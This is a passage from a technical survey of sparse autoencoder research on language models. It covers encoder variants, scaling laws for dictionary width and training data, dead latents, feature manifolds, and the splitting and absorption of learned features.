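Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to handle both problems. Each latent has a prototype w_i, a learned point in the space of activation vectors, and its pre-activation depends on the squared distance to that point:

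z = sparsemax(−λd), with d_i = ‖x − w_i‖²

Here λ is a learned scale, and a larger λ gives sparser codes. Sparsemax projects the scores onto the lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one by subtracting a common amount from every score and setting negative results to zero. The number of active latents therefore varies with the input. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.5, the activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the second distance were 1.3 instead, they would be 1, 0 and 0.

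The first experiment used six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances of 1 and 3 from the centre. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, so no straight line can separate an inner cluster from all the outer ones. Each cluster counted as a concept, and the F1 score measured how well the best latents matched it. A score of 1 means that a latent fires on all of the concept's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on an outer cluster but never above 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

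The second experiment used five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other three designs used more latents for the larger clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them across a range of settings.

These experiments confirm the geometry, but they used data built to violate the assumptions, so they don't show how often language models violate them. The test closest to a language model used a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial English-like grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. On DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE had the most monosemantic latents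 for all ten image classes. That comparison used only 200 latents, fewer than the 768 entries in the activation vector, but SAEs for language models normally have many more latents than entries.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments use mutually exclusive concepts. Each point belongs to one cluster and each word in the grammar has one part of speech, but superposition is a problem because several features are present at once. SpaDE's activations always sum to one, which suits choosing among alternatives better than listing everything present. Hindupur and colleagues say their argument also holds for overlapping concepts, though the pattern of latents firing together may differ. They don't claim that SpaDE is the best SAE in general, and their broader conclusion that different designs can find different concepts in the same model doesn't require it to be.

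### Opposite concepts and AbsTopK

ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all prevent negative activations. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this splits concepts with two opposite ends into two latents. Suppose a model represents gender along one direction, with "man" at +2 and "woman" at −2. In these SAEs, a latent can only add a positive multiple of its dictionary column, so it covers one end, and the SAE needs a second latent with the opposite column to cover the other.

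AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. For pre-activations of (3.0, 1.2, 0.8, −2.5) and k = 2, TopK returns (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) and AbsTopK returns (3.0, 0, 0, −2.5). Zhu and colleagues found a latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in pairs of sentences that differed only in that word.

In tests on four models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at most sparsity levels. A later experiment used the SAEs to steer the two larger models towards safer behaviour. HarmBench measures the safety gain, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, measures the damage to other abilities. The comparison includes difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between the average activation vectors of two labelled sets of texts.

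| Model and layer | Score | Unsteered | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |

On Gemma, AbsTopK improved safety about as much as the other SAEs did, but it lost less than one point on MMLU while they lost more than three. It also roughly matched difference-in-means, even though simple supervised methods often steer better than SAEs. In the reconstruction tests, however, the researchers varied JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting its threshold by hand, which may have put JumpReLU at a disadvantage. A fair comparison might also give TopK twice the width, because each AbsTopK latent can write in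 two directions.

Allowing negative activations can also merge unrelated features. Such features can point in opposite directions if they rarely occur together, as in the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂ and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Two ReLU latents could separate f₁ from f₂, but one AbsTopK latent would respond to both and be polysemantic. Whether AbsTopK helps therefore depends on how many opposite directions in a real model have opposite meanings, and a few examples like "man" and "woman" can't establish that.

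### The limit of a one-step encoder

Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each activation vector to find the best sparse code given the dictionary. An SAE instead learns one encoder and applies it to every vector, which takes much less compute. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and the amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states formally that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to give an optimal code for every vector.

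*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard encoder can't always recover a model's features. The proof assumes N features, at least two of which can be active together, stored in M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but large enough for an ideal method to recover the features.

The proof starts with one feature at a time. When only feature 1 is present, with strength a, its latent must have a pre-activation of a, and feature 2's latent must have one that is zero or negative, say −p. When only feature 2 is present, with strength b, the pre-activations must be −q and b. The encoder is linear up to this point, so when both features are present the pre-activations add up to a − q and b − p. These are correct only if p and q are zero. The same holds for every pair, so each feature must affect its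 own latent and no other. That requires N independent directions, but the activation vector has only M dimensions.

The theorem shows that errors must occur somewhere, but it doesn't establish how large or frequent they are in a language model. A related result gives some idea of how much a better method could gain. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost as the square of the number of active features, while sparse optimisation needs a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

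O'Neill and colleagues tested stronger encoders on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, classical sparse coding recovered codes that matched the true ones over 10% better than the SAE's did. They then trained three encoders with 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small:

| Encoder | Reconstruction error (normalised) | L0 | Dead latents | Median interpretability score |
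| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step, ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | None | about 0.6 |

The interpretability score is automated and calculated as an F1 score instead of a correlation. The extra layer improved the error, L0 and this score, but doubled the share of dead latents. The iterative method is harder to judge because its L0, which counts only activations above 0.00001, was much lower. The researchers also think they trained it poorly.

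Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because a stronger one might extract information that the language model can't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since an activation vector is already the product of many layers of computation. Their scores don't settle the disagreement, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it. O'Neill and colleagues also say the extra layer's large advantage still needs an explanation.

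### Iterative inference in 2026

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) extend the impossibility result in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. In their example, either rain or a sprinkler could have wet the lawn. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, because rain already accounts for the lawn. How much the roof should count against the sprinkler depends on whether the lawn is wet, but a one-step encoder gives the roof the same weight every time. They prove that if two features' directions overlap without being parallel, no function of one fixed weighted sum can give the exact probability that either feature is present. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU, Gated SAEs with shared weights and BatchTopK with fixed thresholds. It doesn't cover TopK, whose latents compete with each other.

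Their alternative, BeFOND, has no encoder. It estimates the probability that each latent is present, subtracts what overlapping latents already explain, then repeats both steps several times. It uses natural gradients both to make these estimates and to learn the dictionary. Natural gradients measure an update by how much it changes the model's probabilities instead of how far it moves the parameters. Under ordinary gradient descent, a feature's updates are proportional to its frequency, so an isolated feature present on 1 token in 10,000 learns a hundred times more slowly than one present on 1 in 100. The natural gradient removes this dependence on frequency under the idealised conditions of their theorem.

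They trained BeFOND and several other SAEs on 50 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations, and also tested JumpReLU SAEs that Google had trained on 8 billion. These are the results with 524,288 latents:

| Method | Probing accuracy, one latent | RAVEL score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | below 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Google's JumpReLU SAEs | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative inference with a standard optimiser | 0.751 | 0.685 |

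BeFOND has its clearest advantage on RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one attribute, such as the country a city is in, while leaving the others alone. RAVEL results are therefore evidence about the model's computation. BeFOND's lead in probing is only 1.5 percentage points, and the differences are smaller when the probe can use five latents. BatchTopK may also have needed more than 50 million training tokens. The comparison with Google's SAEs avoids this problem, but they used differently prepared activations.

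Iteration alone can't explain the gains, since the other iterative method did worst on both tests. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which replacing an SAE's encoder with iterative inference, while keeping its dictionary, did not close the gap in feature recovery. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the dictionary and how the SAE learns it. BeFOND also takes more compute to run, because it needs repeated steps for every token.

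### Training on the model's output

End-to-end training changes the objective instead of the encoder. A standard SAE has to reproduce every large component of the activation vector, including any that later layers ignore. An end-to-end SAE inserts its reconstruction into the language model, runs the remaining layers, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The loss is

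L = KL(y ‖ ŷ) + λ‖z‖₁

where y and ŷ are the original and new probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. This loss assumes that a feature is worth a latent only to the extent that it affects the output.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. On GPT-2 Small, their SAEs needed fewer than half as many active latents as standard SAEs to preserve the model's predictions equally well. They trained these SAEs on nearly the same quantity they used to compare them, so some advantage is to be expected. A reconstruction can give the right output through different computations in the later layers, so they also tested a version trained to match the activations in those layers.

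We can't tell from these experiments whether the gains would add up if the methods were combined. Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU, while O'Neill and colleagues compared deeper encoders only with a ReLU SAE and an iterative method. SpaDE and BeFOND were tested against other baselines, on different models and with different measures. End-to-end training might help less with a better encoder, if both remove the same unnecessary latents. To find out, researchers would have to train the variants on the same activations, with the same width, L0 and compute, and tune each one equally well.

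## What do the scaling laws say, and what do they leave out?

A wider dictionary trained for longer reconstructs activation vectors better, and several groups have measured by how much. They summarise their results as scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs and used to predict larger ones. Most are power laws such as error = A·n^−a, in which every doubling of the width n cuts the error by the same percentage, about 10% if a is 0.16. The laws help with planning expensive runs, but they describe reconstruction, and drawing conclusions about features from them requires further assumptions.

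### How Anthropic divided its compute

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the product of its width and the number of training steps, so a fixed compute budget allows either a wide dictionary trained briefly or a narrow one trained for a long time. Anthropic's April 2024 notes describe a sweep over both quantities on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. The team looked for the combination with the lowest training loss at each budget, where the loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty.

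Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this analysis to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. When they divided each compute budget optimally between width and training steps, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The optimal width and number of steps also grew as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and used the analysis to decide how long to train the largest. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average.

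Templeton and colleagues used the loss as a proxy for interpretability. They had found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to give interpretable latents, but they called the loss "an imperfect metric" and had little confidence that it was the best one. The loss also can't be used to choose how heavily to penalise activity, because losses computed with different penalty weights aren't comparable. Anthropic chose the weight by checking which one gave the most useful latents, so the scaling law can be used to optimise width and training time only after someone has judged which weight is best. The April notes add that the link between loss and usefulness "may break down at sufficient scale".

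### Dead latents

Width is a poor measure of a dictionary's size if many of its latents never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, and the dead share rose steeply with width:

| Latents | Dead | Live latents (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

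The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. A curve of error against width would therefore mix the benefit of extra latents with the growing failure to train them. Gao and colleagues had seen up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, so they needed a remedy before they could measure the effect of width alone.

Their two main measures against dead latents were the matched initialisation and the auxiliary loss described earlier. The auxiliary loss typically trained 512 dead latents at a time, with a weight of 1/32, and added about 10% to the compute. In tests on GPT-2 Small with 2 million latents, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell with either measure. With both, 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead, far below the 35% that Templeton and colleagues reported for an SAE a quarter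 as wide.

Earlier remedies for dead latents included resampling, which periodically reinitializes their weights, and "ghost grads", an auxiliary loss similar to the one above. Anthropic reported in its April notes that neither improved the loss under its new recipe, which left fewer than 1% of latents dead. But when Templeton and colleagues followed much the same recipe, 65% of the latents were dead at the largest width. A remedy that works on a small dictionary may therefore fail on a large one, so anyone who extrapolates a scaling law should check the share of dead latents again at the new width.

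### Training to convergence

Gao and colleagues first repeated Anthropic's type of analysis with TopK SAEs. Reconstruction error followed a power law in compute, although the smallest SAEs were off the trend. They considered this approach "arguably unprincipled" because researchers want an SAE for its latents, not its reconstructions, and because comparing errors across SAEs of different widths is unfair, since a wider dictionary has an easier task even at the same k.

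A wider SAE has more possible sets of active latents, so it can encode more information about each vector with the same number active. Choosing 32 latents out of 131,072 can convey about 426 bits, not counting how strongly each one fires, while choosing 32 out of 1,048,576 can convey about 522 bits. We should therefore expect the wider SAE to have a lower error even if its latents are no more meaningful.

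The team therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, to find the best reconstruction their method can reach at each width. The number of tokens required grew roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 Small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 exponent, eight times as many latents need about 3.9 times as many tokens. Each token also takes roughly eight times as much compute, so the total compute rises about 31-fold.

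This trend can't continue forever. With k fixed, the average latent fires on k/n of the tokens, so in the same example it fires about half as many times during training. Gao and colleagues note that if the token budget kept growing more slowly than the width, the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero. They also lacked the compute to train the 16-million-latent SAE to convergence, so it isn't part of this series.

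At k = 32, larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, and their errors fell more slowly as width increased. An SAE width that is adequate for a small model will therefore probably give a higher error on a larger one at the same sparsity.

### The joint law

Gao and colleagues combined width and sparsity in a single formula, fitted to SAEs trained on GPT-4:

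L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation vector, so an L of 0.4 means the SAE explains 60% of the variance.

The first term is a power law in width with the exponent 0.017 + 0.042 ln k. This comes to 0.163 at k = 32 and 0.221 at k = 128, so extra width helps more when more latents can be active. The second term contains no n. It is the irreducible error, a floor that no increase in width can lower according to the fit. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

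| k | Width | First term | Floor | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 131,072 (2^17) | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 32 | 1,048,576 (2^20) | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 128 | 131,072 (2^17) | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 128 | 1,048,576 (2^20) | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |

Multiplying the width by eight lowers the error from about 0.42 to 0.36 at k = 32, and from about 0.34 to 0.28 at k = 128. Starting from the smaller dictionary at k = 32, quadrupling k would lower the error more than multiplying the width by eight. Increasing the width further would also reduce the error little, because halving the first term again at k = 32 would take about 71 times as many latents, and the floor already accounts for more than half the error at a million latents.

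A researcher can't use the formula to choose k, because it predicts a lower error for every increase in k at these widths. It also holds only when k is small compared with the dimension of the activation vector. On GPT-2 Small, where that dimension is 768, the trends began to bend at about k = 256 and bent sharply at 512. At k = 512, many latents fired on a large share of tokens, and the SAEs' error depended much less on width. Gao and colleagues think that at this point an SAE reduces its error more by learning the few hundred directions that explain the most variance, which any dense method could find, than by learning directions that are each used rarely.

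### Why the error levels off

Gao and colleagues' fits were substantially worse without a floor on the error. They hadn't expected one, since an unlimited dictionary could include a direction for every possible vector. Their tentative explanation is that activations contain a spectrum of components, some with much more structure than others, and that the error on the least structured ones falls very slowly with width. They tested the extreme case by training SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. The error fell as n^−0.04, where n is the width, against about n^−0.26 for real GPT-2 Small activations. Doubling the width therefore removed less than 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on the real data. Over the range of widths that anyone can train, the error from a component like this noise would look constant, so the floor may not be strictly irreducible.

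A second explanation is the shape of the data. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate law to each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs that Google had released. At an L0 of 50, the width exponent started high at the input, fell to a low in the middle of the network, and rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through, where it came within about 0.03 of Gao and colleagues' value of 0.181. Gao and colleagues took their GPT-4 activations from that same relative depth, so their law may overstate how much extra width helps in the middle layers.

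Zaher and colleagues then measured the geometry of each layer's activations. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a vector can change while remaining typical of the layer, and curvature is how quickly the surface formed by such vectors bends. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. Both measures change with depth, which could have produced the correlation by itself, but they predicted blocks of layers left out of the fit better than any of the curves based on depth alone.

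Curvature matters because k active latents can only produce vectors in a flat space of at most k dimensions. The gap between a curved surface and the flat space tangent to it at a point grows with the square of the distance from that point. On a circle of radius 1, the gap is about 0.02 at a distance of 0.2 and about 0.08 at 0.4. A circle fits in two dimensions, so an SAE could represent it with two active latents, but a surface that bends through many dimensions may need more than k active latents.

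Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues separated them by training TopK SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in error at the largest width they trained, 51% compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

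The artificial experiment is good evidence that curvature can produce something that looks like a floor. The evidence from Gemma is weaker because most layers have SAEs at only two widths, which is too few to tell whether the curve is levelling off. The researchers could therefore estimate a floor at only six layers. Among those six, the floor was higher in layers with more curvature and higher intrinsic dimension. Google also trained the wider SAEs for different lengths of time, so some of the measured effect of width may be due to training time.

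### How much data a dictionary needs

The token counts above treat every training token as new, but researchers often store activation vectors and train on them several times. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, separated the total number of training tokens from the number of different activation vectors. They trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs with k = 32 on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with widths of roughly 16,000 to 128,000. For each width and token budget, they varied the number of different vectors from 1/128 of the budget to the full budget.

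Reconstruction improved quickly as they added different vectors, then levelled off. At the largest budget, 1.28 billion tokens, these were the smallest sets that came within half a percentage point of the best variance explained:

| Width | Different vectors needed | Passes over them | Best variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16k | 20 million | 64 | 65.3% |
| 32k | 40 million | 32 | 68.1% |
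| 64k | 80 million | 16 | 70.3% |
| 128k | 160 million | 8 | 72.0% |

The number of distinct vectors needed doubles when the width doubles. This is consistent with the n^0.65 scaling that Gao and colleagues found, because they measured total tokens to convergence, and Koriagin and colleagues only tested set sizes a factor of two apart. Repeating stored vectors can't replace adding new ones, because the SAE can't learn a feature that appears only in vectors that were never stored. But repetition saves a lot of storage, since all 1.28 billion vectors would take up 9.54 tebibytes, while the 20 million for the narrowest SAE take about 153 gibibytes.

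Their fitted law for the share of variance explained is

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 n^−0.486 − 0.440 N_eff^−0.477

The published values come out correctly if n is in thousands of latents and N_eff is in millions of vectors. N_eff is the number of fresh vectors that would be worth as much as the repeated ones:

N_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different vectors, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how quickly the benefit of repetition declines. The fitted R* falls from about 24 at the smallest width to 8 at the largest, so wider dictionaries benefit less from repeated data. At a width of 32,000, R* is about 17. Sixteen passes over 40 million vectors, or 640 million in total, therefore train the SAE about as well as 436 million fresh ones. According to the law, repeating vectors instead of using 640 million different ones lowers explained variance by about 0.4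 percentage points.

The ceiling of 0.760 corresponds to an error floor of 0.24, close to the 0.20 that Gao and colleagues' law gives for GPT-4 at the same k. The width exponents differ much more, at 0.486 and 0.163. The two studies used different models, layers and training methods, and Koriagin and colleagues covered only an eightfold range of widths with one training run per setting. Over a range that narrow, a high floor with a steep slope can fit about as well as a low floor with a shallow one. Koriagin and colleagues don't claim that their coefficients apply elsewhere, and running a small sweep on another model would be safer than reusing them.

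### Where reconstruction error misleads

The same reconstruction can score well on one measure and poorly on another. When Gao and colleagues put the output of their 16-million-latent SAE back into GPT-4, the model kept 98.2% of its predictive performance, on a scale where zero is its performance with the activation vector deleted. Deleting the vector does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale. But GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. What GPT-4 gained from the other 90% could include much of what makes a large model worth studying.

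Lower reconstruction error usually goes with better predictive performance. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law connecting the two when they fixed L0 and varied only the width, but it failed when they changed k after training. Wider SAEs are usually better, but there are exceptions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on Qwen3-1.7B's attention outputs preserved the model's performance less reliably with 65,000 latents than with 16,000 at the same L0. The paper suggests that the larger dictionary broke stable features into fragments, but it didn't test this.

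Measures of the latents themselves follow the scaling curves even less closely. Koriagin and colleagues evaluated 24 of their SAEs on several such measures. As they added different vectors, sparse probing accuracy barely changed, though reconstruction improved a lot. Feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific one fires instead, got worse at two of the three widths. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends treating reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to tell meanings apart and downstream loss as separate outcomes, and these results support that advice.

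### When one feature takes most of the latents

It is tempting to read a falling error curve as a steady discovery of new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this reading is correct. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. Training an SAE then becomes a matter of dividing n latents among the features. If feature i occurs on a share p_i of tokens and receives m_i latents, the total loss is

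Σ p_i L_i(m_i), with Σ m_i = n

where L_i is the loss on feature i when it is present.

Suppose first that every feature is either on or off. One latent captures such a feature completely and a second adds nothing, so the best SAE with n latents uses one for each of the n most common features. If feature frequencies fall with rank i as p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), the loss from the features not yet captured falls as n^−α, which is the familiar power law. Each added latent then captures a new, rarer feature.

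A feature can also take up several dimensions, like the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. When they trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, each of which fired on a shorter arc. This could continue until there were dozens of latents, but the shorter arcs probably don't help anyone understand the circle.

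Now suppose that the loss on every feature falls as m^−β. In the best allocation, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, which means that p_i m_i^−(β+1) is equal for all features. It follows that m_i ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β). Everything depends on whether this exponent is steeper than −1:

- If β is larger than α, it is shallower than −1. Common features need only a modest share of the latents, and the number of features found grows in proportion to n.
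- If β is smaller than α, it is steeper than −1. The most common features take a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as wide finds about 5.4 times as many features. The error follows a power law in both cases, so you can't tell from the shape of the curve which case applies.

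A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues ran a numerical simulation, with α = 0.5, in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either on or off. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million went to the manifold, because dividing it more finely lowered the loss more than finding the next rare feature would have.

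Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on α and β, which are both unknown. Michaud and colleagues measured how often the latents of two Google SAEs fired and found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to conflict with their definition, under which the slope is −(1+α) and α would be negative. Latent frequencies also may not match feature frequencies, because splitting a manifold among many latents would change how often each latent fires. They also estimated α from the scaling laws of language models and got values from 0.07 to 0.34, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

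To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. Hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions could absorb at least 10,000 latents and gave a β of about 0.05, which would be low enough to cause trouble under most of these estimates of α. But every point on a hollow sphere has the same strength, whereas real features vary in strength. When the researchers let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause the problem in practice.

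Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct signs in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. If thousands of latents were dividing up one manifold, many dictionary columns should point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour, but few did. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead. Many of the surviving latents fired on single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE had started to divide up a manifold before some of the latents involved died. Close neighbours were more common in an image model, Inception-v1, though these could be duplicate latents. The researchers therefore leave the question open. The test on Gemma would also miss a manifold of many dimensions, where many latents can lie on the same manifold without any two being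 close together.

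## Does a larger dictionary find more features, or different ones?

The extra latents in a larger dictionary might capture features that the smaller one missed, narrower versions of features it already had, or combinations of those features. Reconstruction error can fall in all three cases, so researchers have to compare the latents themselves. They have compared latents across SAEs of different widths, and across SAEs of the same width trained with different random seeds or amounts of data.

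### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, one latent of a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits and one for passages that encode ASCII characters.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that respond to the first letter of a token, using SAEs that Google had trained on Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, two latents represented "starts with L", one for capitals and one for lowercase. To detect such splits, the researchers added latents to a sparse probe one at a time and counted a split whenever the probe's F1 score rose by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. The researchers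 don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and some people will want the finer distinction.

However, the general concept can lose its own latent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "punctuation mark" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The language model may still use the general concept, but its direction now exists only as a component of the decoder directions of the three narrower latents.

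### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, measured how much of a wider dictionary is new by moving latents from one SAE to another, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. For each latent in a wider SAE, they found the most similar decoder column in a narrower one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called the latent novel if the similarity was below 0.7 and overlapping otherwise.

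Adding a novel latent from the wider SAE to the narrower one usually lowered the reconstruction error. Adding an overlapping latent usually raised it, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice, so these latents had to replace their counterparts in the narrower SAE. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel relative to the one with 768, and adding them all to the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it fired, the narrower SAE's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the wider SAE.

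A larger dictionary therefore does find more features, but many of its latents are versions of ones in the smaller dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues summarise the stitching results by saying that only a third of the wider dictionary's latents are novel when the width doubles. However, about half of the wider dictionary is needed just to replace the narrower one. If every old latent keeps one counterpart, two-thirds of the added latents are novel and one-third are further versions of old ones. These shares depend on the similarity threshold, which Leask and colleagues set by inspecting the results. They needed a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.7 for Google's SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

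Some overlapping latents resembled several latents of the narrower SAE at once, which splitting can't explain. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. The sparsity objective therefore favours a "blue square" latent if the dictionary has room, even if the model represents blue and square separately.

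Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the dictionary columns of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 columns. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

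This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that the language model itself uses those components. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, and a model could use "Einstein" as a single unit whose direction happens to lie near those for scientists and Germans.

### Absorption

Splitting leaves latents whose descriptions are accurate, but absorption leaves a general latent with gaps where more specific latents fire instead.

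Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe a latent for "starts with S" in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. It had an F1 score of 0.81 and fired on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short", where a latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder column had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity to the "starts with S" direction. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

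The researchers then asked the model to name the token's first letter and switched off latents one at a time. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S. If they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent beforehand, switching it off had little effect. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into the "short" latent.

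The sparsity objective rewards this arrangement. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. Every token with f₂ also has f₁. Now give the two latents these weights, where δ sets the amount of absorption from 0 to 1:

| | Encoder row | Dictionary column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent 1, "starts with S" | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Latent 2, "short" | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

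On another word beginning with S, the activation vector is f₁. Latent 1 has an activation of 1, latent 2 stays off, and the output is f₁. On "short", the vector is f₁ + f₂, latent 1 has an activation of 1 − δ and latent 2 has an activation of 1. The output is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

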